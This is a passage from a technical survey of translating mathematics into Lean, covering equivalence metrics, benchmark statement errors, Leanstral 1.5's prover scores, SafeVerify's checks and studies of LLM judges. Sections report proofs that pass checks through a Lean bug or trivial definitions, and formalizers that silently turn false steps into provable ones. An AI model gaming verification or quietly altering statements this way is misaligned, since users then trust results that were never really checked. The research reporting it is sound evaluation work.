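BEq+ is better for comparing models than for judging single statements. When GPT-4o used the best sampling method that Poiroux and colleagues tried, human reviewers found 45.1% of its translations correct, while BEq+ accepted 23.4%. But across 65 combinations of model and method, BEq+ scores had a correlation of 0.974 with human scores, compared with 0.655 for the share of translations that compiled.

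They also report a false acceptance. The reference statement is that if an integer a divides an integer b among the Gaussian integers (numbers of the form x + yi), then a divides b among the ordinary integers. The candidate is only that if a divides b, then a divides b. BEq+ accepted the candidate because its simplification tactics could finish the proof without using the reference.

Li and colleagues explain that such cases get through because only the first step of BEq+ checks that a proof names the other statement. The later strategies insert the name themselves, and a proof can name a statement without needing it. Yu and colleagues built 50 pairs of unrelated theorems, such as "n · 1 = n" for natural numbers and "s = s" for strings of text, and BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them, depending on the prover. They also tested a stronger prover on ProofNetVerif. Of 2,236 pairs labelled unfaithful,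 BEq+ accepted 2 in its original form and 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna. That is still under 1%, but an increase is what the argument about equivalence predicts.

### Errors in references and human labels

All of these figures depend on human judgement, in either the labels or the references. Review by people who know both the mathematics and Lean is the most reliable measure available, but it is slow and expensive, and reviewers make mistakes.

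ProofNet, the source of the exercises in ProofNetVerif, has 371 undergraduate problems with reference statements. Poiroux and colleagues found errors in 118 entries (31.8%) when they checked the Lean 4 versions in circulation. In each of three rounds, they read every statement, then ran a prover to see whether its proofs relied on flaws the readers had missed, and finally used a program to search for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. The corrected version is ProofNet#. If a reference is wrong, a measure like BEq rejects faithful candidates and accepts those that repeat the error.

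Two groups have since rechecked the ProofNetVerif labels. Li and colleagues changed 102 of the 471 "faithful" labels they reviewed in the test portion, and Yu and colleagues disagreed with 340 of 1,127 across the whole set. Not all of the disputed labels were mistakes, because the criteria differ. The original labels were based on comparing the candidate with the English. Li and colleagues check whether the candidate is equivalent to the reference, and Yu and colleagues check whether one English sentence could faithfully describe both. Under Yu and colleagues' criterion, "if n is odd, then 8 divides n² − 1" for natural numbers differs from the same claim for all integers, though each follows easily from the other.

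Li and colleagues also chose 88 of their 102 cases because their own programs had failed to accept the pair, which could favour their method. Relabelling raised the method's recall from 51.4% to 65.6%, but BEq+'s recall rose almost as much, from 48.8% to 61.8%. Their method therefore had higher recall than BEq+ under both the old and new labels.

### Structure-aware equivalence and SemantEq

In October 2026 both groups proposed replacements for BEq+. Instead of relying on a weak prover, they changed what the prover has to prove.

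Yu and colleagues' structure-aware equivalence compares statements part by part. If the statements have hypotheses, a single matching of their variables must make the hypotheses equivalent as a group and the conclusions equivalent, and neither proof of equivalence may assume the hypotheses. This test separates (A) from (C). Let K be the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints, and let f(x) = x. Then f has no maximum on K, so the conclusion of (A) is false while that of (C) is true, and the two conclusions can't be equivalent. For statements without hypotheses, such as equations, the two sides must also match, so 1 + 1 = 2 doesn't count as a translation of a true equation with different sides.

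The program ACE classifies pairs as equivalent, inequivalent or inconclusive. The first two verdicts come with checks that Lean has verified. ACE accepted none of the 50 pairs of unrelated theorems and none of the 50 pairs with small changes of meaning. Of the 787 ProofNetVerif pairs still labelled faithful after the recheck, it accepted between 56.5% and 58.6%, slightly fewer than BEq+, which accepted 60.7%. It declared about 32% inequivalent, which means only that those pairs fail ACE's strict definition of equivalence. Under that definition, "P implies Q" is not equivalent to "not Q implies not P", and a < b is not equivalent to a + 1 < b + 1.

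SemantEq, from Li and colleagues, puts the restriction on the proof. Two statements are equivalent if a chain of permitted steps leads from each to the other. There are four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, for example the order of hypotheses;
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library;
- adding a variable or filling one in;
- weakening the statement in a simple way, for example by dropping part of the conclusion.

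In the example about finite groups, Mathlib has a theorem that n is even if and only if n % 2 = 0, so one rewriting step turns either version into the other. No step lets the prover prove the target without using the other statement. The program checks this on the proof term passed to the kernel, not on the tactics that produced it. In one check, the program removes the other statement, runs the proof again, and rejects the proof if it still works.

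On the ProofNetVerif test pairs with the new labels, SemantEq's search program had a precision of 100% and a recall of 65.6%, compared with 95.8% and 61.8% for BEq+. On 100 unfaithful pairs that Li and colleagues selected or built to be difficult, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq accepted none. They know of one false acceptance by SemantEq elsewhere in ProofNetVerif.

They then tested a strong prover, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 407 faithful and 104 unfaithful pairs. When the prompt allowed any valid proof, it proved both directions for 45 of the 104 unfaithful pairs, so a test that required only a compiling proof would have accepted over 40% of them. SemantEq's audit of the proof terms rejected all 45. When the prompt asked for proofs in the spirit of the permitted steps, the audit accepted 330 of the 407 faithful pairs, compared with 266 for the search program. In this test, a better prover improved recall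 without visibly reducing precision.

Some rewriting theorems have their own hypotheses, which a proof from the library may satisfy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a theorem could in principle connect any two statements the library proves equivalent, and they describe an acceptance as evidence of a faithful rewording, not as proof.

### ShadowBench

Han and colleagues check each candidate against a set of "shadows" rather than comparing it directly with a single reference. Shadows are smaller theorems, prepared for each problem, that follow from the intended statement and together imply it. For the claim that merge sort sorts lists, one shadow could be that the output is in order and another that it is a rearrangement of the input. A candidate passes if it compiles with its proof, implies every shadow, and follows from all the shadows together. A candidate stating only that the output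 is in order should fail the check for the second shadow.

Logically, this is equivalence again, and merge sort does rearrange its input, so an unrestricted prover could prove the second shadow without using the candidate. The checks probably prevent this in practice because they are short proofs written in advance for a statement of the expected form, with no open-ended search for a proof.

The benchmark has 178 problems in eight areas of mathematics. A language model drafted the shadows, Lean checked that each set was complete, and five mathematicians reviewed the material. The first draft was complete for 85% of the problems, and writing the checks took about ten minutes per problem. The best system tested, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools, produced 110 files that compiled, of which 20 passed. On the outputs of six other agent set-ups, the shadow test agreed with the experts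 in 98.8% of cases and made no false acceptances. BEq+ agreed in 80.6% of cases. It did badly partly because it compares only the final theorems and ignores the agent's own definitions. A mistake in those definitions can change what the theorem means.

ShadowBench, SemantEq and structure-aware equivalence all need a formal version of the statement that people already trust. Someone who asks Leanstral 1.5 to formalize a new claim doesn't have one, so they must rely on LLM judges, back-translation, tests of the statement's consequences and their own reading of the Lean code.

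## Benchmarks that hand Leanstral 1.5 the formal statement

Most of the published evidence on Leanstral 1.5 comes from benchmarks for provers. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues point out in *SAGE* (2026) that such benchmarks largely assume someone has already translated the problem faithfully. The table lists Mistral AI's scores and who translated the problems.

| Benchmark | Content | Who wrote the formal statements | Leanstral 1.5 |
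|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 problems, from school level to the International Mathematical Olympiad | its makers, with later corrections by others | 100% on validation and test |
| PutnamBench | 672 problems from the Putnam, a US and Canadian undergraduate contest | its makers, by hand | 587 solved (87%) |
| FATE-H | 100 graduate-level problems in abstract algebra | its makers | 87% |
| FATE-X | 100 PhD-level problems in abstract algebra | its makers | 34% |
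| FLTEval | pull requests to the Fermat's Last Theorem project | mostly the project's contributors | 28.9% with one attempt, 43.2% with eight |

Writing these statements by hand took a lot of work. The first version of *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contained 1,692 formalizations of 640 theorems, in Lean 4 and two other proof assistants. According to the benchmark's website (Trishul Lab, *PutnamBench*), about 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so they aren't theorems until somebody fills in the answer. PutnamBench keeps the answer separate from the theorem, so a model can either be given the answer and asked to prove it correct, or be asked to find the answer too. Mistral doesn't say which test it ran.

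A careless translation into Lean can make a question that asks for a value trivial. For example, "What is 2¹⁰?" might become `∃ x : ℕ, x = 2 ^ 10`, meaning that some natural number equals 2¹⁰. This compiles, but a prover can prove it by giving `2 ^ 10` as x, without calculating anything. PutnamBench provides the formal statements, so Leanstral 1.5 does not have to decide how to translate such questions.

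### Attempts, tokens and cost

Provers are usually scored by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and attempts are independent, its probability of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this probability over all problems.

On FLTEval, Leanstral 1.5 solves 28.9% of tasks in one attempt (pass@1) and 43.2% within eight (pass@8). If it had a 28.9% chance on every task, it would solve about 93% of them within eight attempts. Its actual pass@8 is less than half that, so it must solve some tasks nearly every time and fail on most of the others however often it tries. According to the July announcement, the first Leanstral scored 21.9% at pass@1 and 31.9% at pass@8, but in March Mistral AI gave 31.9 as the score for sixteen attempts, so the improvement at eight attempts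 is uncertain.

The PutnamBench result also allows eight attempts per problem. Mistral shows how it depends on the number of tokens the model may use in each attempt:

| Tokens per attempt | Problems solved | Share of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | 7% |
| 200,000 | 244 | 36% |
| 1 million | 493 | 73% |
| 4 million | 587 | 87% |

The last two steps add 249 and then 94 problems. Each solved more than half of the problems that remained, so the curve had not obviously flattened at 4 million tokens. With eight attempts, that budget allows up to 32 million tokens for a single problem. Mistral still puts the cost at about $4 per problem, compared with an estimated $300 or more for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 at its high setting, which solved seven fewer.

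Other systems have since finished the benchmark or were already close. Aleph, a closed system from Logical Intelligence that coordinates other companies' language models, had solved 668 problems by January 2026. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that Aleph reached all 672 on August 25, at an average cost of $73.98 per problem and a maximum of $1,468.74. The whole set cost almost $50,000, but would cost about $2,700 at Mistral's price. Leanstral 1.5 is therefore still much cheaper, and its weights are open.

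Comparing attempts between such systems is harder than comparing costs. Aleph starts once per problem in each run, but it called Lean 2,538 times on average for each problem it solved, and 37,061 times for one of them. A user on Lean Zulip (2026), the Lean community's chat forum, asked what the number of attempts on the PutnamBench leaderboard even means.

The FLTEval comparison is also dated. Mistral compared Leanstral 1.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.6% at seven times the cost. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude has since written a complete Lean proof of the theorem, working largely autonomously for 11 days.

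### How SafeVerify checks a proof

A Lean proof can appear to compile without being valid. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let the tactic `apply?` insert a hidden `sorry`. Combined with a certain type error, this made Lean drop the theorem without an error message, so the kernel never checked it. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed solutions relied on the bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench.

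SafeVerify guards against such accidents and deliberate tricks. It takes a compiled target file with the theorems to prove and a compiled submission with the proofs. The steps below come from the manual that Reservoir hosts for the version under Mistral's name.

1. SafeVerify replays both files through the kernel, which checks every declaration again. Lean code can tamper with Lean's record of what it has accepted, and this step exposes theorems that got onto the record without a valid proof. By default it covers only the two files, not the libraries they import.
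2. For every theorem or definition in the target, SafeVerify looks for one in the submission with the same name, kind and type. A theorem's type is its statement, so this step prevents the model from proving something else.
3. Definitions must also have the same body as in the target, unless the target's version depends on `sorry`.
4. The submission may use only Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type. A leftover `sorry` fails here as well.
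5. SafeVerify rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, which could otherwise satisfy a type by looping forever.

The `apply?` proofs should fail at step 2, since the compiled file contains no theorem of the required name.

If the target is the theorem about the sum of two even integers, a submission that proves it for rational numbers fails at step 2, and one that assumes the result as a new axiom fails at step 4. A submission that passes every step has proved the target. But SafeVerify is designed to treat the target as correct, so if the person who wrote it had typed ℚ instead of ℤ by mistake, the rational version would pass and a submission that put the integers back would fail.

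Mistral says it used SafeVerify in training but doesn't say whether it also used the tool to check the benchmark results. PutnamBench's maintainers have used SafeVerify for some submissions to their leaderboard.

### Definitions in FLTEval

FLTEval is the only benchmark here that may involve formalization, because some of its tasks should require new definitions. Neither of Mistral's announcements mentions tasks where the model must write a theorem's statement from an English description.

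If the grading works like SafeVerify, even a target theorem about an open definition may not be enough to rule out a wrong one. Here is a small target file for a function that should double a number:

```lean
def twice (n : ℕ) : ℕ := sorry

theorem twice_even (n : ℕ) : Even (twice n) := by
  sorry
```

This submission passes:

```lean
def twice (_ : ℕ) : ℕ := 0

theorem twice_even (n : ℕ) : Even (twice n) := ⟨0, rfl⟩
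```

The function returns 0 for every input, and 0 is even. A second target theorem, `twice n = n + n`, would rule this out. How well FLTEval tests definitions therefore depends on how tightly the theorems in each pull request constrain them. In a real project the theorems may constrain them fairly tightly, because later results have to use the definitions. Mistral released the benchmark openly with Leanstral 1.5, so others can check this task by task.

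### What 100% on miniF2F means

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared all 488 problems in miniF2F with their Lean statements. They found discrepancies in more than half and corrected over 300 of the statements. Sixteen were impossible to prove, 13 of them in the test set and 3 in the validation set. One of the sixteen, with a shorter name, is:

```lean
theorem cube_root (r : ℝ)
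    (h : r ^ (1 / 3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1 / 3 : ℝ) = 3) :
    r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778 := by
  sorry
```

This is correct for the cube root taught at school. But for a negative number r, Mathlib's `r ^ (1 / 3 : ℝ)` is half the cube root of |r|, a side effect of a definition that also has to work for complex numbers. For r = −(3 + √5)³, or about −143.6, the power is (3 + √5)/2 and its reciprocal is (3 − √5)/2, so their sum is 3, as the hypothesis requires. The conclusion is false because r³ + 1/r³ is negative.

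With 13 unprovable statements among 244, nobody can prove more than 94.7% of the test set. So Mistral's 100% can't come from this version, unless it counted disproofs as solutions, as it did in one of the training environments. Mistral doesn't name the version it used. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, this is common in papers that report miniF2F scores, and it makes the scores hard to compare. Their automatic checks gave different results for different versions:

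| Version of miniF2F | Problems | Statements with a counterexample | All defects proved by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 version, November 2023 | 488 | 5 | 13 |
| Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 version, later | 488 | 0 | 6 |
| Harmonic's version | 485 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimina-Prover's version (test set only) | 244 | 0 | 1 |
| Ospanov and colleagues' two corrected versions, each | 488 | 3 | 8 |

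The last row is puzzling because Ospanov and colleagues say they have a Lean proof of every statement in their corrected versions, and a proved statement can't have a counterexample. Either the two groups looked at different files or one of them is wrong.

Google DeepMind tested its prover AlphaProof on another version of miniF2F. Reservoir's *MiniF2F* says this version removes all known false statements and strengthens many others to match the English. Mistral could have used this version, Harmonic's or Yang's later one, and as far as these checks show, a perfect score would be possible on any of them.

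If the checking was sound, a perfect score shows that every statement in the set is provable, but not that the model solved every competition problem, because many of the Lean statements are easier than the originals. Ospanov and colleagues classed 88 of the 488 as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified. One problem asks for the maximum of AMC + AM + MC + AC, where A, M and C are nonnegative integers that add up to 12. The answer is 112, reached when A = M = C = 4. In the Lean version, the model only has to prove that the expression is at most 112, not that any choice of numbers reaches it. The Lean statement would still be true with 1,000 in place of 112.

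Ospanov and colleagues measured the effect of such faults by giving provers both the original and the corrected statements. The strongest prover in their test was Goedel-V2. These are its results on the test and validation sets together, with up to 32 attempts per problem:

| Fault in the original statement | Problems | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 16 | 0 | 9 |
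| Simplified | 88 | 75 | 68 |
| Excessively simplified | 81 | 73 | 55 |

Goedel-V2's score on the whole test set fell from 82.0% to 74.2% because weak statements had raised it more than unprovable statements had lowered it. Leanstral 1.5 is a much stronger prover and might lose less, but Mistral has not published results on both versions.

Removing the false statements doesn't remove the weak ones, which are harder to find by machine. Harmonic's version has no defects in the table above, but it still contains a weak statement. The original problem defines a new operation, a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ, and the task is to prove that 2 ∗ 6 = 100. In the Lean statement, `2 ^ 6 + 6 ^ 2 = 100`, the translator has already applied the definition, which was all the problem tested apart from arithmetic.

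### Corrections to PutnamBench

Lean users began to find suspicious statements in PutnamBench soon after its release. On Lean Zulip (2024), David Renshaw and Adam Topaz pointed out two that give their variables default values. A smaller example shows the danger:

```lean
theorem looks_true (c : ℕ := 2) : c + c = 4 := by
  sorry
```

This theorem is about every natural number c, and it fails for c = 3. The `:= 2` makes it look like a theorem about the number 2, but that only tells Lean which value to fill in when somebody later uses the theorem without choosing c.

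As provers improved, they started to find such errors themselves. In December 2025, when AI systems could solve most of the benchmark, the mathematician Joseph Myers wondered on Lean Zulip (2025) whether a problem that none of them could solve might have a faulty statement. Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph found counterexamples to 15 of the formal statements while producing 668 solutions. By August 2026, the company had counted 28 corrected problems, about 4% of the benchmark, and PutnamBench's maintainers had accepted all 28 corrections. The company doesn't say whether the 28 include the earlier 15.

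These errors can explain only some of the 85 problems Leanstral 1.5 left unsolved. Even if Mistral used a version with all 28 errors and the model failed on every affected problem, the other 57 failures would have other causes. Some of the errors may instead have made problems too easy, in which case correcting them would make the benchmark harder for the model.

Aleph's corrections are also the closest these results come to a test of translation. Aleph had both the English problem and the Lean statement, detected a mismatch between them, and proposed a new statement, which people at Logical Intelligence checked by hand. Mistral reports nothing similar for Leanstral 1.5 on these benchmarks.

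### From proving to translating

Leanstral 1.5 is a strong prover for its price. It can work on a proof for millions of tokens, and on PutnamBench most of its successes needed more than 200,000 tokens per attempt. This proving ability is useful to someone who already has a faithful formal statement.

The methods behind these scores don't carry over to translation. More tokens help with a long proof because Lean keeps reporting which goals remain, but it gives no further feedback on a translation once the file compiles.

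Repeated attempts have a similar limit. Suppose a model translates a certain sentence faithfully 30% of the time. Eight independent attempts have a 94% chance of including at least one faithful translation. If the attempts were proofs, Lean could pick out a correct one. With translations, the user has eight files that compile and no program that can reliably identify the faithful ones. If the user picks one at random, the chance that it is faithful is still 30%.

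## Controlled experiments on translating statements

Measuring translation requires giving a model only the English and grading the formal statement it writes. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) did this with 227 university-level statements from four free textbooks: 97 from algebra, 63 from topology, 48 from real analysis and 19 from complex analysis. Tests like BEq can't be the main measure here because the books contain no Lean code to serve as a reference translation, and many of the statements have several faithful versions.

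Instead, they accept a translation if it compiles and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both grade it at least 9 out of 10. A grade of 9 allows only a tiny mismatch, while 7 or 8 means something noticeable has changed. The compile-faithfulness gap is the share of statements that compile minus the share that both judges accept.

### Checking the judges against people

For the independent check, Zhang and colleagues gave 60 randomly chosen statements to Aristotle, a Lean reasoning system from Harmonic. One output was missing. Three reviewers scored the other 59 without seeing the automatic judges' grades, and their majority verdict matched the judges' in 54 cases (91.5%). The judges accepted two translations that the reviewers rejected, and rejected three that the reviewers accepted. LeanScorer, the judge that adds up scores for the parts of a statement, agreed with the reviewers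 on only 45 of the 59.

Zhang and colleagues also built an agent that runs GPT-5.2 with several tools. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 accepted translations by this agent. Three reviewers examined all 67 of its translations that compiled but failed the test, and considered 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. The judges therefore rarely accept an unfaithful translation, but they do reject some faithful ones.

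The reviewers made mistakes too. One of Aristotle's translations, about an infinite series, uses Mathlib's `HasSum` as a hypothesis. For real numbers, `HasSum` implies that the series still converges when every term is replaced by its absolute value, which the textbook doesn't assume, so the Lean theorem covers fewer series than the English one. Both judges and two of the three reviewers missed this.

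### Results for eight systems

The first seven systems in the table had one attempt at each statement and no tools.

| System | Kind | Compiles | Accepted | Gap (points) | Accepted, as a share of what compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general-purpose | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | general-purpose | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 83% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 68% |
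| Kimina-Autoformalizer | formalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 37% |
| Herald | formalizer | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 47% |
| Goedel-Prover | prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 30% |
| Kimina-Prover | prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | general-purpose, with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 66% |

(The StepFun and Kimina rows cover 217 of the 227 statements.)

A small gap is unimpressive if few translations compile. Gemini has the smallest gap because it failed to produce valid Lean for more than 70% of the statements. The agent has the largest gap but also by far the most accepted translations.

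The provers did worst, partly because they failed to follow instructions. The prompt asked for a single statement ending in `sorry`, but they often wrote proof steps, malformed code or no statement at all. Most of their output that compiled was also wrong.

For the agent, the reviewers confirmed that real translation errors made up 23.8 of the 29.5 points in the gap. Humans did not audit the seven other systems this way, so Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine each rejected output with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol check Claude's verdicts. Real errors made up between 78% and 100% of the gap for six of the seven. Gemini had only three rejections, one of which was a real error. Many of the errors were crude, such as tautologies, the word `True` in place of the content, or hypotheses that contradict each other.

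### A set of matrices without the identity

The agent's mistakes were often harder to see. One textbook exercise is to show that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if G is closed under products and inverses. On paper this takes one line. For any A in G, the inverse of A is also in G, so their product, the identity, is in G.

The agent's translation amounts to this:

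```lean
theorem identity_mem {n : ℕ}
    (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (nonempty : G.Nonempty)
    (mul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (inv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G := by
  sorry
```

The formal statement follows the English almost word for word, but it is false. Singular matrices have no inverse, but Mathlib sets their inverse to the zero matrix, much as it assigns a value to division by zero. Let n be at least 1 and let G contain only the zero matrix. The product of zero with itself and the "inverse" of zero are both zero, so they are in G. Every hypothesis holds, but the identity is not in G. The paper proof fails at its last step because zero times its "inverse" is zero, not the identity.

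The textbook calls G a matrix group, which implies that all its members are invertible. One more hypothesis says so in Lean:

```lean
    (unit : ∀ A ∈ G, IsUnit A)
```

GPT-5.2 gave the agent's version a 6 and Gemini gave it a 10. The three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. Trying to disprove the statement would have been more decisive than any of these five scores, because the counterexample is so small.

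The agent also misstated the theorem that an analytic function g on a region has a logarithm exactly when (1) g is never 0 there and (2) g sends every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. Its version of (2) introduces a loop but never uses it, so the condition always holds. The agent therefore claimed that every g without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without the origin.

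### What compiler feedback adds

The agent could run Lean and read the error messages, search Mathlib and the web, and ask Herald for a first draft. Zhang and colleagues tested the agent with all eight combinations of these three kinds of tool on all 227 statements, which shows what each kind contributes. The table gives the effect of the error messages for each combination of the other two kinds of tool.

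| Other tools | Compiles, without → with feedback | Accepted, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.8% → 89.4% | 19.8% → 55.9% |
| Herald's draft | 28.6% → 91.2% | 24.7% → 53.7% |
| search | 48.0% → 83.3% | 35.2% → 58.1% |
| both | 53.3% → 87.2% | 37.0% → 57.7% |

Averaged over the four rows, feedback raised the compilation rate by 49.3 points but the acceptance rate by only 27.2. The 22.1-point difference is the increase in statements that compiled but were not acceptable. For example, with no other tools, feedback raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127 and the number that compiled but failed from 9 to 76.

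The agent's design partly explains this. Its prompt includes an instruction to check that the translation is faithful, but the run ends the first time Lean accepts the file. If a hypothesis causes a type error, the agent can remove the error by either correcting the hypothesis or leaving it out.

When the agent had feedback, runs of one or two steps produced an acceptable translation 82.9% of the time, compared with 11.5% for runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements probably take more steps, so this doesn't prove that long repairs make translations worse, but it does give users a reason to read the translated statement more carefully after a long repair.

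Search made the error messages less harmful. When the agent received error messages but no draft from Herald, search reduced the number of translations that compiled but were rejected from 76 to 57, presumably because the agent could look up the right definition instead of working around a missing one. Herald's drafts did not measurably improve acceptance.

These proportions depend on the task. Hirtz and colleagues ran a similar comparison with another model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 300 competition problems, again using LLM judges. Here are the results for their version that translates in four stages:

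| Setting | Feedback | Compiles | Compiles and passes the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| with a written solution | none | 68.0% | 52.7% |
| with a written solution | compiler | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| with a written solution | compiler and critique of meaning | 96.0% | 77.3% |
| problem text only | none | 62.0% | 29.7% |
| problem text only | compiler | 95.7% | 42.7% |
| problem text only | compiler and critique of meaning | 94.7% | 50.3% |

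When the model could read a solution, compiler feedback raised the compilation rate by 27.0 points and the joint success rate by 22.3, so most of the compilation gain was useful. Without a solution, the gains were 33.7 and 13.0 points. Nearly all of these problems ask for an answer, and a model without the answer must guess it or state only that one exists. The judges tended to reject statements of existence even when they were legitimate, so the 13.0-point gain may be too low.

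When Qwen3.6-27B translated problems in a single stage from their text alone, 72.6% of its statements contained an answer that the text didn't give. In the statements that compiled, 46.2% of these guesses were wrong. A theorem with a wrong answer can't be proved, even though the original problem is sound.

A judge inside the loop critiqued each translation's meaning and sent the translation back until it passed. With a written solution, this raised the share of translations that compiled and passed that judge from 74.7% to 93.7%, but the outside judges found an improvement of only 2.3 points. Much of the loop's gain was therefore agreement with one judge. *MathAdv* (2026), a test of theorem provers, uses a more labor-intensive process. After the compiler loop, a second language model and a human expert compare the Lean with the English, and the formalizer has to correct any discrepancy they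 find.

### When the judge errs more than the translator

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues added two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their translations, written without tools, compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively, more than the GPT-5.2 agent's did with all of its tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations of 83.3% of the statements, compared with 20.7% for its own translations in one attempt.

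That leaves 54 rejected translations that compile. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed them and found a translation error in only four. They attributed 32 of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and 7 to both. Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and the review missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues tested it on translations with human labels. Correcting for that rate would still give only about five translation errors.

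Some of the judge's mistakes can be established without a reviewer. GPT-5.2 gave two textually identical statements scores of 10 and 2. In nine cases where it accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, Lean proofs showed that the two were equivalent. These proofs unfolded definitions or matched up hypotheses and conclusions. They did not simply prove each statement separately, which would make any two true theorems count as equivalent.

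One of the real errors shows what is still difficult for these models. The theorem gives the number of groups of a certain kind with n elements. Opus defined different group structures on the same n-element set, but Lean compared them all using the set's built-in operation. In effect, Lean compared each group with itself, so the count was always 1, which is already wrong for n = 4.

The change from mostly real errors to mostly false alarms needs no change in the judge. Suppose a fraction e of a system's compiling translations is unfaithful. The judge wrongly rejects a fraction f of the faithful ones and wrongly accepts a fraction m of the unfaithful ones. Out of all compiling translations, the judge correctly rejects e(1 − m) and wrongly rejects (1 − e)f. The share of rejections that are real errors is therefore

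e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations (f) and misses 10% of unfaithful ones (m), the share of its rejections that are correct depends on how many translations are unfaithful. When 300 of 1,000 compiling translations are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them and 70 of the 700 faithful ones, so 270 of its 340 rejections (79%) are correct. When only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 of the 990 faithful ones, so 9 of its 108 rejections (8%) are correct. Correct and wrong rejections are equally common when the unfaithful share, e, equals f / (1 − m + f), which is 10% in this example.

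The same numbers limit how high a system can score. A judge that rejects 10% of faithful translations will accept only 90% of a perfect translator's output. GPT-5.2 accepted 88% of Astra's compiling translations and 87% of Opus's, so this benchmark can measure little further improvement with this judge. It can still rank systems correctly if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for all of them.

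We don't know how many errors the two models made in total, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also on GitHub, so both models may have seen them in training.

### Translating false statements

Nine of the 227 textbook statements are false as printed. One puts a condition on the wrong one of two topological spaces. Astra and Opus both translated it as written, but GPT-5.2 gave Opus a 10 and Astra a 4 for stating something false. For three others, Opus added a hypothesis that made the statement true, such as that a space is not empty. GPT-5.2 rejected these repairs and gave Astra's literal translations a 10.

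A repaired statement may suit a mathematician who wants a usable theorem, but someone using Lean to check an argument needs the literal version, because the repair hides the mistake they are looking for. In *Magenta* (2026), a system that translates problems together with proposed answers, the judge has explicit instructions to approve a translation that faithfully encodes a wrong answer and not to solve the problem itself.

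In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested how translators handle false input. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked, and had GPT-5.2 make each step false with a small change. A panel of three language models judged 97.8% of the changes successful. Eight translators then each translated both versions of every step into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove and to disprove the resulting statements.

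This design doesn't need reference translations or a judge of meaning. If a true step becomes a statement that Lean can disprove, the translator has introduced an error. If a false step becomes a statement that Lean can prove, the translator has removed an error, an effect Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

In one of their examples, the step assumes that 3ˣ = 5, and the edit changed the correct result, 45, to 51. The Kimina formalizer kept the wrong number but made x a natural number. In simplified form:

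```lean
theorem wrong_result (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) :
    3 ^ (x + 2) = 51 := by
  sorry
```

No natural number satisfies the hypothesis, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean can prove it. The same model had made x a real number when it translated the correct version of the step.

All four specialised formalizers often made silent corrections. The Goedel formalizer was the best at turning true steps into true statements, but on the three harder of the four datasets it also most often turned false steps into true statements. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus, which are not specialised formalizers, made silent corrections much less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the formalizers are trained to produce Lean code that can be proved, and that removing errors is a side effect.

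A good score on this test doesn't show that a translator is faithful. A program that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1 would get full marks. The prover also leaves some statements undecided, so the test gives only a lower bound on the number of errors.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, studied a harder task: translating a theorem together with its written proof. They tested seven systems, including four provers that they prompted to translate. The inputs came from miniF2F and MATH-500, another set of competition problems.

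One experiment changed a single number or symbol, and a language model judged whether the Lean output contained the new version or the original. When the change was in the proof, the four provers and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in an average of 6.3% of the cases the judge could decide. ProofBridge, a model trained to translate proofs, followed it in 41.8%, but it wrote 2² when instructed to rewrite 4 as 5². Every system did better when the same kind of change was in the theorem statement. On miniF2F, ProofBridge followed about 80% of those changes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed about 23%, perhaps because it recognised the original problems.

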